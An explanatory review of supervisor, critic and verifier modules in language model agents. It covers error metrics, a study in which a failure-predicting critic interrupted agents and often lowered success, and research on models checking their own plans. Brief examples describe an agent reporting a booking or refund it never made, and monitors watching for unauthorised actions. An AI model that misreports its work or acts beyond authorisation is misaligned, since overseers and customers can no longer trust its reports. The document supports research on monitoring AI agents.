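# Supervisor and verifier modules in language model agents: when they help and when they harm

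## What a supervisor module is and how its errors are counted

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes actions to carry out a task. The model reads the request, calls a tool such as a database query or a web search, reads the result and chooses its next call, repeating this loop until it stops. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in code. An agent pipeline is the whole system built around the model, including its instructions, its tools, the code that carries results from one step to the next, and any checks developers have added.

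A supervisor module, or supervisor for short, is an added check that judges the agent's work and can affect what happens next. A critic is a supervisor that predicts failure or comments on work in progress. A verifier judges whether a finished answer or end state is correct, and a monitor looks for unsafe or unauthorised actions. Many supervisors are language models, sometimes the same model as the agent under different instructions, but a supervisor can also be a small trained classifier or an ordinary program. The base agent is the agent running without the supervisor, and any claim that a supervisor helps is a comparison with it.

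A customer tells a shop's customer-service agent that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the returns policy, calls the refund tool and sends a confirmation. The full record of these actions and their results is the agent's trajectory. The outcome is whether the payment system now holds a $40 refund to the right card. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which can write that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. The kettle agent can fail in the same way if it promises a refund but never calls the refund tool. It can also refund the wrong order or pay out without checking the customer's identity.

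### What supervisors receive, when they act and what they can do

Supervisors differ in the material they receive, the moment at which they act and the power they have over the agent. These are the common combinations:

| Supervisor | Receives | Acts | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic that warns | Trajectory so far | At each step | Add a message, which the agent may ignore |
| Critic that undoes | Trajectory so far | At each step | Reverse the last action and make the agent retry |
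| Monitor | Proposed action, often with some context | Before the action runs | Block it |
| Verifier at the end | Final answer, trajectory, files or database | When the agent stops | Accept, withhold, or reject and ask for a revision |
| Verifier that selects | Several complete attempts | After all of them | Choose one (post-hoc selection) |

The material a verifier receives limits how useful its verdict can be. A verifier that receives only the sentence "Your refund is on its way" can check the tone but not whether the payment was made. The full trajectory is better, but *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that a recorded trajectory may lack evidence about the final state, so the verifier can judge only what the agent recorded. Letting the verifier inspect the files or the database directly remedies this.

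*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four verifiers that differ in how they inspect an agent's work. Agents had produced spreadsheets, slides and documents for 24 investment-banking tasks, and practising bankers had judged the work against 2,464 yes-or-no criteria. AutoRubric read the trajectory but never opened the files. Archipelago read text extracted from the changed files. Agent-as-a-Judge located and read files in a planned sequence. Gandalf, the paper's own design, opened files in their native formats and decided what to inspect for each criterion. With the same underlying model, one pass over the 24 tasks cost $9.81 with Gandalf and $80.92 with AutoRubric, which sends the whole trajectory to the model again for each criterion. Producing the work had cost $14.36, so checking it with AutoRubric cost more than five times as much.

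The timing of a check matters because an agent's actions can have lasting effects. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) note in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* that a rejection at the end of a task may leave earlier refunds and cancellations in place. Post-hoc selection has the same problem. Three attempts at the kettle refund have to run on copies of the shop's database, or the customer receives three refunds totaling $120.

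A supervisor's ability to judge an agent's work is separate from its power to act on that judgement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the first "verification" and the second "enforcement". A developer can connect the same critic to a warning message or to a mechanism that undoes the agent's action. *VReAct* (2026) defines verification more narrowly and counts a check only if the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work and is binding on the agent. By that standard, an agent rereading its own refund message is not verifying anything, and neither is a critic whose warnings the agent may ignore. The wider literature calls both of these verification.

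### The verdict table

A supervisor that says yes or no is right when it accepts a correct result or rejects an incorrect one, and wrong when it accepts an incorrect result or rejects a correct one. Zhang and colleagues counted these outcomes in a simulated retail help desk much like the kettle shop, with six models working through sixteen tasks. The verifier was the same model that had done the work. It read at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database. A check hidden from both the agent and the verifier determined which results were correct.

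| | Verifier rejected | Verifier did not reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result was wrong | 83 (caught) | 54 (misses) | 137 |
| Result was correct | 16 (false alarms) | 76 (correct passes) | 92 |
| Total | 99 | 130 | 229 |

A false alarm is a flag on work that was correct or harmless. A miss is a pass for work that was wrong or dangerous. Recall is the share of wrong results that the supervisor flags, here 83 of 137, or 61%. Precision is the share of flags that fall on wrong results, 83 of 99, or 84%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct results that the supervisor flags, 16 of 92, or 17%. Researchers call a verifier sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, as with some proof checkers and plan validators. A sound verifier has no misses, but it may still raise false alarms.

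The base rate is the share of results that are wrong before anyone checks, which in this table is 137 of 229, or 60%. It strongly affects precision, so a verifier that is useful with a weak agent can raise mostly false alarms with a strong one. Suppose the shop switches to a better agent that gets only 100 of every 1,000 requests wrong, and the verifier keeps its 61% recall and 17% false alarm rate. The verifier now catches about 61 failures and raises about 157 false alarms on the 900 good results, so its precision drops from 84% to 28%.

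The base rate also makes accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, misleading. In the banking data the agents had met 66.3% of the criteria, so a verifier that always answers "met" is right 66.3% of the time but finds no unmet criteria. Dücker and colleagues therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed on the unmet criteria. Gandalf scored 0.864 and Archipelago 0.852, a difference that could be due to chance. Agent-as-a-Judge scored 0.702 and missed 296 unmet criteria per pass, compared with 115 for Gandalf.

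F1 can also hide changes in the mix of errors, because it weights misses and false alarms equally. Running Gandalf on a different model, GPT-6.1-Sol, barely changed F1, even though misses fell by 92 per pass and false alarms rose by 155. The two versions would perform quite differently for a shop deciding whether to release refunds unattended.

The meaning of "positive" differs between papers. For Dücker and colleagues, a positive is an unmet criterion, so a false positive is a false alarm. *VeriCUA* (2026), on agents that operate phones and desktop computers, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) use the opposite convention. In both, a positive is a run that the verifier passes as successful, so a false positive is a missed failure. The meaning of recall therefore differs too. VeriCUA's recall of 87.9% on a set of Android tasks is the share of good runs that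 it passes, while Gandalf's recall on the banking criteria, which works out at about 86%, is the share of bad work that it catches.

### Ranking and calibration

Many supervisors, especially critics, score the risk of failure between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. To judge the scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and ranking every failed run above every successful one gives 1.0.

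Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the predicted outcomes. If a critic assigns a 20% risk of failure to each of a hundred runs, around twenty of them should fail. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency across groups of predictions with similar stated probabilities, weighted by group size.

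Suppose the kettle agent handles ten refunds and botches two. A critic gives the two botched runs a risk of 0.9 and the eight good ones a risk of 0.6. It ranks the failure as riskier in all sixteen pairs of a failed and a successful run, so its AUROC is 1.0. But its probabilities are badly calibrated. None of the eight runs it gave a 60% risk failed, and its expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. If the developer has set the system to step in whenever the risk exceeds 0.5, it will interrupt all ten runs, including the eight that needed no intervention.

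Milder versions of this occur in practice. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict failure in agents built on three different models. The critic ranked runs by GLM-4.7 more accurately than runs by MiniMax-M2.1 (AUROC of 0.966 against 0.897), but its probabilities for GLM-4.7 were less well calibrated (calibration error of 0.355 against 0.133). Medical statisticians have long known this problem. *Calibration*, a paper on clinical prediction models, describes how an algorithm can rank patients well and still overestimate the risk for every patient, whether or not they develop the illness.

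Bad calibration is the easier fault to repair. Vasudev and colleagues used temperature scaling, a standard method, to rescale the critic's outputs with a single fitted constant per agent model, and the calibration error for GLM-4.7 fell to 0.150. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) notes that such corrections preserve the order of the scores and so leave AUROC unchanged. They can still change behaviour substantially if the intervention threshold stays fixed. In Vasudev and colleagues' setup, the critic intervened when predicted risk exceeded 0.6, and after rescaling it intervened 71% less often on GLM-4.7.

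A supervisor can also be well calibrated and useless. A critic that answers "20%" for each of the ten refunds has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a similar result from training experiments. Training lowered an agent's average stated confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, against an actual success rate per step of 0.057. Calibration error dropped sharply, and the paper attributes much of the drop to the agent having learned the base rate.

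A predictor can get a high AUROC by identifying which tasks are hard, even if it can't tell which attempts are failing, and this problem matters more for agents than for most classifiers. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each, solving the easier task nine times and the harder one once. A predictor that ignores the content of the runs and assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easier task and 0.9 to every attempt at the harder one scores an AUROC of 0.900 over the twenty runs. Within either task it scores 0.500, which is no better than chance.

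In the larger collections of runs that the team studied, more than 99.93% of the failure-success pairs behind the reported AUROC came from different tasks or different models. With task and model held fixed, monitoring early in a run gave an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. The team estimates that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. A high published AUROC may therefore be better evidence about where to allocate computing time than about when to interrupt a run, for which it is weak evidence.

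### Accuracy, uptake and the performance of the whole system

All of these measures describe the supervisor's verdicts, so what the agent does with a verdict must be measured separately. Uptake is how often the agent changes its work after the supervisor objects, whether or not the change fixes an error. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed ten agents that work by typing commands and check their own solutions. The checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents then repaired 49% of the errors exposed, so roughly 30% of wrong solutions were both found and fixed.

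System performance is a further quantity, and it depends on which outcome the operator cares about. The retail verifier of Zhang and colleagues delivered its verdict after the work was over, so the agent had no chance to respond and the number of correct results stayed at 92 of 229. What changed was the share of episodes that came to a close with a wrong result accepted as done, which fell from 57.21% to 20.96%. The team weighs such effects with a simple sum:

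net value = V × (gain in success rate) + L × (fall in rate of accepted wrong results) − added cost

Here V is the value of a correct result and L is the loss from accepting a wrong one. A verifier that only withholds results adds nothing to the first term, so its benefit depends on L. If the shop can resolve an unpaid refund with little more than an apology, the check may not be worth running. The sum also leaves out the trouble caused by withholding the 16 correct results, unless the operator adds that to the cost.

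A supervisor that acts during the task can raise or lower the success rate. The critic of Vasudev and colleagues had an overall AUROC of 0.94, but switching it on lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed another's. The effect depended on how many failing runs the interruptions rescued and how many otherwise successful runs they spoiled. The team uses this tradeoff to derive a break-even failure rate for the base agent.

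## A critic that interrupts agents when it predicts failure

Vasudev and colleagues at the company Writer tested whether a critic that predicts failure accurately also prevents it. They built the critic from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, because a critic that runs at every step has to be fast. The agents ran on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 in smolagents, an open-source agent framework.

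The team trained the critic on 7,636 trajectory steps from two benchmarks, HotPotQA and GAIA. HotPotQA contains questions whose answers combine facts from more than one article, and GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and using tools. The team labelled each step with the final outcome of its run, so even sound steps in failed runs counted as failing. On 1,372 steps from 21 tasks kept out of training, the critic's AUROC was 0.94 overall and 0.98 on Qwen's runs alone. Differences in task difficulty may account for part of the score, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found with other failure predictors.

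In live use, the critic estimates the probability of failure at each step, and the system interrupts the agent when the estimate exceeds 0.6. The system can interrupt up to three times per task, and the agent can take up to 15 actions. The team tested two kinds of interruption. "Rollback" undoes the agent's last action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. "Append" leaves the action in place and adds a message that says the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure" and asks the agent to reconsider, without giving a reason. The team tested both kinds with the critic's raw probabilities and with temperature-scaled ones, making four versions for each agent.

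### The break-even failure rate

Suppose the base agent attempts N tasks, fails F of them and solves the other S. The team then runs the same tasks with the critic switched on. Of the F failures, C now succeed, and of the S successes, B now fail. The recovery rate r is C/F and the disruption rate d is B/S. The number of solved tasks changes by C − B. Dividing by N, and writing p for the base failure rate F/N, gives:

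change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The critic helps when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p·(r + d) > d, and so the break-even condition:

p > d / (r + d)

The same r and d can help a weak agent and harm a strong one, because a strong agent has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to lose. In one pass over 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly by itself. With the critic on, 7 of its 42 failures succeeded and 11 of its 58 successes failed, so r was 17% and d was 19%. At those rates, the critic helps only if the agent fails more than 53% of the time by itself. Qwen-3-8B failed 42% of the time, and it answered four fewer questions correctly with the critic on.

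The formula holds by definition for the runs used to measure r and d. It becomes a prediction when a developer measures r and d on a few tasks and applies them to others. The team tried this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that was not in the critic's training data. In a pilot of 50 tasks with Qwen-3-8B, p was 0.89, r about 0.12 and d about 0.56. The break-even failure rate was therefore 0.56/0.68, or 0.82, and the expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

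Rollback gained 4.7 points in the pilot, but r and d were estimated from the same pilot, so this agreement does not test the prediction. The full set of 202 tasks provides a better test. The base agent failed 94.2% of those tasks, so the pilot's r and d would predict a gain of about 8 points. The best version gained 2.8. The predicted gain was in the right direction but nearly three times too large, which is unsurprising because the pilot's estimate of d rested on about five solved tasks per run.

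### Results on three benchmarks

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over repeated runs. "Rescaled" means after temperature scaling.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Rollback, raw | Rollback, rescaled | Append, raw | Append, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
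| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

On HotPotQA, no version beat the base agent. GLM-4.7 was unchanged at best, Qwen-3-8B lost at least 2.3 points, and MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38.5% at best. That fall means the interruptions made MiniMax miss about 40% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, or more if they also rescued some of its failures.

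All twelve results on GAIA were worse than the base agent's. With 30 tasks, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Several of the smaller losses could therefore individually be due to chance, but MiniMax's loss of 30 points or more is too large to be chance.

The gain on ALFWorld is much less certain than the losses elsewhere. The team reports a p-value of 0.014 for Qwen's 2.8-point gain and treats the result as directional, since the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. The gain also came from the best of four versions. If the p-value has not already been corrected for testing four versions, a simple correction raises it to 0.056. The team also writes that no version did harm on ALFWorld, but three of the twelve results in the table are below the base agent's, by up to 1.3 points.

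The paper's pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions do not fit these success rates. On HotPotQA and GAIA together, MiniMax had 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would have left its success rate almost unchanged. GLM had 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would have been a clear gain. The success rates are the safer evidence, and the published r and d for a particular model are not reliable enough to apply to another system.

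### Where the harm comes from

The team ran further tests on HotPotQA, mostly with Qwen-3-8B, to find which part of the design was at fault. The most informative test replaced the critic with rollbacks at random moments, at the same rate as the critic's. The agent succeeded 49% of the time with random rollbacks, 51% with the critic, and 57% without interruptions. The critic's timing may help by somewhat more than two points, because the same version averaged 54.7% over the three main runs, but it never made up for the harm done by interrupting.

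Changing the threshold did not help either. The team tried six values from 0.4 to 0.9, and none reached 57% success. Success ranged from 43% at 0.5 to 54% at 0.7. It rose and fell with no clear trend, as one would expect from samples of 100 questions, so 0.7 is probably not a real optimum.

Despite an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen's runs, the critic did not do far better than a random timer, partly because it interrupted so many runs. In the pass with 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, it interrupted at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions. The base agent had failed only 42 questions, so at least 36 of those 78 were among the 58 it could answer. False alarms also accumulate over a run. If a critic raises a false alarm on 10% of steps, independently, it will interrupt 41% of good runs that last five steps. An AUROC computed over stored steps does not measure this accumulation, and at the threshold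 the team used, the critic was much less accurate in practice than one would expect from its AUROC.

Every disruption that the team found on HotPotQA involved a question that the base agent had answered correctly at step 0 or 1. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, and the agent answered "Gweilo" at once. After three interruptions it returned Chinese characters instead of the English term, and the benchmark marked it wrong. Another asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer but began to search after the critic interrupted. The search triggered another interruption, and the run ended after 18 steps with no answer. With MiniMax, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, enough to account for its entire collapse on HotPotQA. Falling back on the agent's first answer when the steps ran out might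 have prevented much of that collapse.

The recoveries happened in the same way. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, the agent first guessed Carter. The interruptions led it to look up the answer, and it correctly found that it was Seals. An interruption at the first step discourages the agent from answering from memory, which helps only if its memory is wrong.

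Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against interrupting before step 2, and estimate that this rule recovers 2 to 3 points. A stricter rule, which allowed no interruptions until after step 5, gave a success rate of 53% on HotPotQA. If all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, the stricter rule should have restored success to about 57%, so either the gap is noise or later interruptions also do some harm. On ALFWorld, the stricter rule removed the critic's benefit. Qwen's success rate was 5.8% with warnings alone, the same as without a critic, and 4.3% with rollback.

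Changing the message helped some agents and hurt others. Removing the text from the warning raised Qwen's success from 49.7% to 52.0% but lowered GLM's from 71.0% to 68.7%. When the team replaced the fixed warning with a message that the agent's own model wrote for the situation, Qwen's success rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its base rate, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The published template for these messages contains an instruction to stop, the predicted probability of failure and a request for a different approach. It does not include a request to identify what is wrong with the current approach, so the experiment provides little evidence about feedback that contains a diagnosis.

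A larger critic did not predict failure better. With identical training settings, a model of 14 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.905, against 0.936 for the small one. The best of four configurations of the larger model reached 0.927. The team attributes this to the narrow training data, which came from only two benchmarks. They never connected the larger critics to an agent, so their effect on success is unknown.

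Temperature scaling helped in some places and hurt in others. It divides a probability's log-odds by a fitted constant, T, and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. The fitted values were 8.81 for GLM, 2.27 for Qwen and 1.05 for MiniMax. The interruption threshold stayed at 0.6, so rescaling was equivalent to raising the threshold on the raw probability to about 0.97 for GLM and 0.72 for Qwen, and leaving it at about 0.60 for MiniMax. Interruptions per task fell from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM, from 2.36 to 1.74 for Qwen, and from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax.

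Interrupting less often causes fewer disruptions but also fewer recoveries. On GAIA, where interruptions did harm, rescaling raised GLM's success rate with warnings from 23.3% to 31.1%. On ALFWorld, where interruptions helped a little, rescaling lowered Qwen's success rate by about a point with either kind of interruption, though differences that small could be chance. MiniMax had the most to gain from fewer interruptions, but rescaling barely reduced them because the critic's probabilities for it were already close to calibrated. Calibration brings the critic's estimates of failure closer to the actual rates, but it doesn't predict the effect of an interruption.

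### What a perfect critic would add

To separate the quality of the predictions from the effect of the interruptions, the team calculated what would happen if rollback applied only to runs that fail without it. Such a policy never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, so d is zero and the gain is p·r. For comparison, they also calculated the result of running each question twice and always choosing the better attempt.

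| Agent on HotPotQA | Failure rate without a critic | Points gained with a perfect critic | Points gained by a perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36.0% | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.7% | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 43.0% | 7.7 | 11.0 |

The paper's text reports a gain of 11 to 17 points from choosing between two runs, but its table supports only 6.7 to 11.0. With a perfect critic, rollback rescued 18% of Qwen's failures, 16% of GLM's and 11% of MiniMax's, calculated by dividing the gains by the failure rates. Most failing runs still failed after another try even with perfect prediction, which is the paper's strongest evidence that prediction was not the main obstacle. The comparison with two runs somewhat favours selection, because selection requires a second complete attempt at every question and a real selector will sometimes choose wrongly.

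The last column also shows how much an agent's results vary without a critic. In every 100 questions, Qwen's second run solved 11 that the first had missed, which is 26% of the first run's failures. Since both runs have the same average success, the second must also miss about 11 that the first had solved, or 19% of the first run's successes. A developer who compared two plain runs would therefore measure an r of 26% and a d of 19% for a supervisor that does nothing, and these are about as large as the rates measured with the critic on. The errors cancel in the net change, and the break-even rate is 43%, which equals the agent's own failure rate. But individual "recoveries" and "disruptions" may be due to chance unless both runs share the same history up to the interruption.

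### How far the results carry

The team deliberately kept both kinds of interruption simple and presents them as a baseline for more careful designs. All the live experiments used the 0.6-billion-parameter critic and one agent framework. HotPotQA dates from 2018, and an agent can answer many of its questions from memory in its first step. An agent that handles refunds or edits files has to act before it can finish, so it may not suffer the same early harm.

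Much of the high failure rate on ALFWorld is due to the setup. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% success for Qwen3-14B on undisturbed ALFWorld runs with up to 64 actions per task. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 5.8% with up to 15 actions. The step limit can't explain the whole gap, because the larger model was also tested on a different selection of tasks. A developer whose agent fails 94% of these tasks would do better to look at the step limit and the model before adding a critic to gain 2.8 points.

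Interrupting a smolagents system on GAIA can save money without lowering its success rate. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a supervisor that acts only after an explicit error, a repetitive pattern of actions or an overlong result from a tool. Simple rules detect these events, and the supervisor can then correct the material, offer guidance or let the agent continue if its repetition is productive. With GPT-4.1 as the model, success stayed at 50.91% and the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) fell by 29.68%. This is a better result than any of the twelve on GAIA above.

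### What a better interruption has to achieve

The break-even condition is equivalent to d/r < p/(1 − p). The disruption rate must therefore be lower than the recovery rate for an agent that fails half its tasks, and less than a ninth of the recovery rate for one that fails 10%. A perfect critic achieved recovery rates of 11% to 18% on HotPotQA. At those rates, the disruption rate for an agent that fails 10% of its tasks would have to be below about 1% to 2%. Agents have improved a great deal since these experiments, and the requirement gets stricter as their failure rate falls.

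Ignoring random variation, d is the share of good runs that the supervisor interrupts, multiplied by the share of those interrupted runs that it then spoils. r is the share of bad runs that it interrupts, multiplied by the share of those that it then rescues. A designer can adjust the trigger, which determines how many good and bad runs the supervisor interrupts, or the content of the interruption, which determines how many of those runs it spoils or rescues.

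A good trigger needs to distinguish the errors an agent will fix itself from those it won't, because agents correct many of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in recorded runs. Without help, the agents fixed 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. A critic that interrupts as soon as it detects such an error may disrupt the repair. The team trained a predictor to identify the errors that agents would not fix. It outperformed five alternatives but still missed between a quarter and two fifths of those errors, depending on the agent, and the team did not test it by interrupting live runs.

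Xiao and colleagues did interrupt agents, and they controlled for luck by branching two runs from the same state, one with the interruption and one without. The interruption was mild. The system performed an extra "look" action and showed the agent its current surroundings. Even so, when they did this immediately in 93 runs that were on course to succeed, 6 failed. They then trained a small statistical model to estimate the chance of success with and without the extra look, so that the system would interrupt only when the difference justified the risk.

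They tested it on 75 new tasks under four conditions, three of which deliberately gave the agent outdated or incomplete information. Success rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, with 11 rescues and 2 disruptions. r was about 12%, similar to the rates on HotPotQA, but d was only about 1%, which puts the break-even failure rate near 7%. Nearly all the improvement over the HotPotQA critic came from disrupting fewer runs that would have succeeded. The evidence that the model needs to predict the effect of an interruption is weaker. A plain error detector that intervened about as often gained 2.0 points, with 6 rescues and no disruptions, and the difference between the two could be chance. The errors were also artificial, and checking again is a natural way to correct outdated information.

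The content of an interruption can change both the recovery rate and the regression rate. *RIPPLE* (2026), a study of coding agents, restarted an agent from identical states and varied only the critique it received. A generic critique led to recovery in 42.0% of cases and regression in 6.1%. A fluent but misdirected critique led to recovery in 25.6% and regression in 18.9%, which was worse than no critique. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a generic block on suspect tool calls raised the precision of the agent's call parameters from 49.7% to 66.1% but cut recall from 54.8% to 41.9%, because the block did not specify what to fix. Specific feedback raised precision to 69.8% and left recall nearly unchanged at 54.4%. Specific advice is therefore worth giving only if the supervisor usually identifies the fault correctly.

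Meta has used specific advice in production. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor that runs alongside the company's coding agents without blocking them. It looks for loops, failed tool calls and departures from the user's instructions, and adds guidance specific to each fault it finds. In a 15-day randomised trial on live traffic, tool-call failures fell by 4.2%, tokens per session by 5.3% and interventions by engineers by 4.2%. The trial did not measure whether more tasks succeeded. The paper also reports a "recovery rate" of 91% after a single intervention, but this is the share of flagged faults that did not return, with no comparison to similar faults left alone, so it should not be read as r. In a separate, more informative comparison, the supervisor found faults in 15.1% of its checks when it gave guidance and 18.6% when it only detected faults.

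A critic that interrupts can also supply a better action instead of asking the agent to find one. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated retail help desk. A random draw before each tool call determined whether a reviewer would see it, so differences in the final outcome measure the effect of reviewing. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. For an agent built on the small model GPT-5 nano, review raised task success for both calls that read data and calls that changed it. Nine rules that each reviewed only one type of call all had positive estimated gains. Luna is a newer model and could replace the agent's calls, so some of the gain may come from its own ability at the task and would shrink with a stronger agent. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, the average effect of reviewing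 read calls was close to zero, although reviewing the calls that fetched account details still helped.

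## Models that check their own plans, compared with exact checkers

Vasudev and colleagues' critic had to predict how an unfinished run would end, which a verifier doesn't have to do when it checks a finished answer. In 2023, several research groups hoped that a language model could check its own answers this way, looking for faults in each answer and then writing a better one.

### Self-correction in 2023

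In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, then criticise and revise it for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks and three models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. The largest gains came on tasks such as dialogue writing, where people or GPT-4 judged which version was better. On grade-school mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback there was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so the model usually had no criticism to act on. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points.

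In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a note on why an attempt had failed and kept it for the next attempt. GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, rose from 80% to 91%. On HotPotQA, the agent did not have to discover its own failures, because the system told it whether each answer matched the correct one. On programming problems, the agent ran tests that it had written itself. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 68% with tests and reflection, and 52% with reflection alone. Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was finished, so it kept editing programs that already worked.

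*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement remains when nobody tells the model which answers are wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (CommonSenseQA).

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After two rounds of self-correction | Retrying only wrong answers |
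|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

A system that retries only wrong answers has a disruption rate of zero, like the perfect critic, but it needs the answer key to identify them. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than it changed incorrect answers to correct ones.

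Huang and colleagues also traced one of the Self-Refine gains to a difference in the prompts. The task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When they put the full description in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### GPT-4 as solver and checker

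*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) uses problems whose solutions a short program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24, as in 4 × 6 × 1 × 1. In graph colouring, it gives each point one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with unrelated words in place of the usual names.

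The loop begins with GPT-4's answer to the problem. The system then uses a new prompt containing that answer to have GPT-4 check whether it is correct and, if not, identify what is wrong. If GPT-4 judges the answer correct, the system stops and returns it. Otherwise, the system adds the criticism to a prompt containing all earlier attempts and criticisms, and GPT-4 tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

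For comparison, the team replaced GPT-4 as the checker with ordinary programs. A mathematics library evaluates the arithmetic, a loop over the connections checks the colouring, and VAL, a plan validator, follows the plan step by step. These programs are sound verifiers and also accept every correct answer, so their disruption rate is zero, which makes the break-even failure rate zero too.

The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved in each domain, followed by GPT-4's error rates as a checker. The team measured the error rates on a separate set of answers, most of which it constructed for the purpose.

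| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact checker names the first error | GPT-4's false alarm rate | GPT-4's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 97.1% | 0.5% |

### How a false alarm loses a solved problem

GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings in the test collection. At that rate, it would reject about 15 of the 16 correct colourings it had produced at the first attempt. It would then have to colour those graphs again, and the new colourings might be wrong. The loop also stops whenever GPT-4 accepts a wrong colouring.

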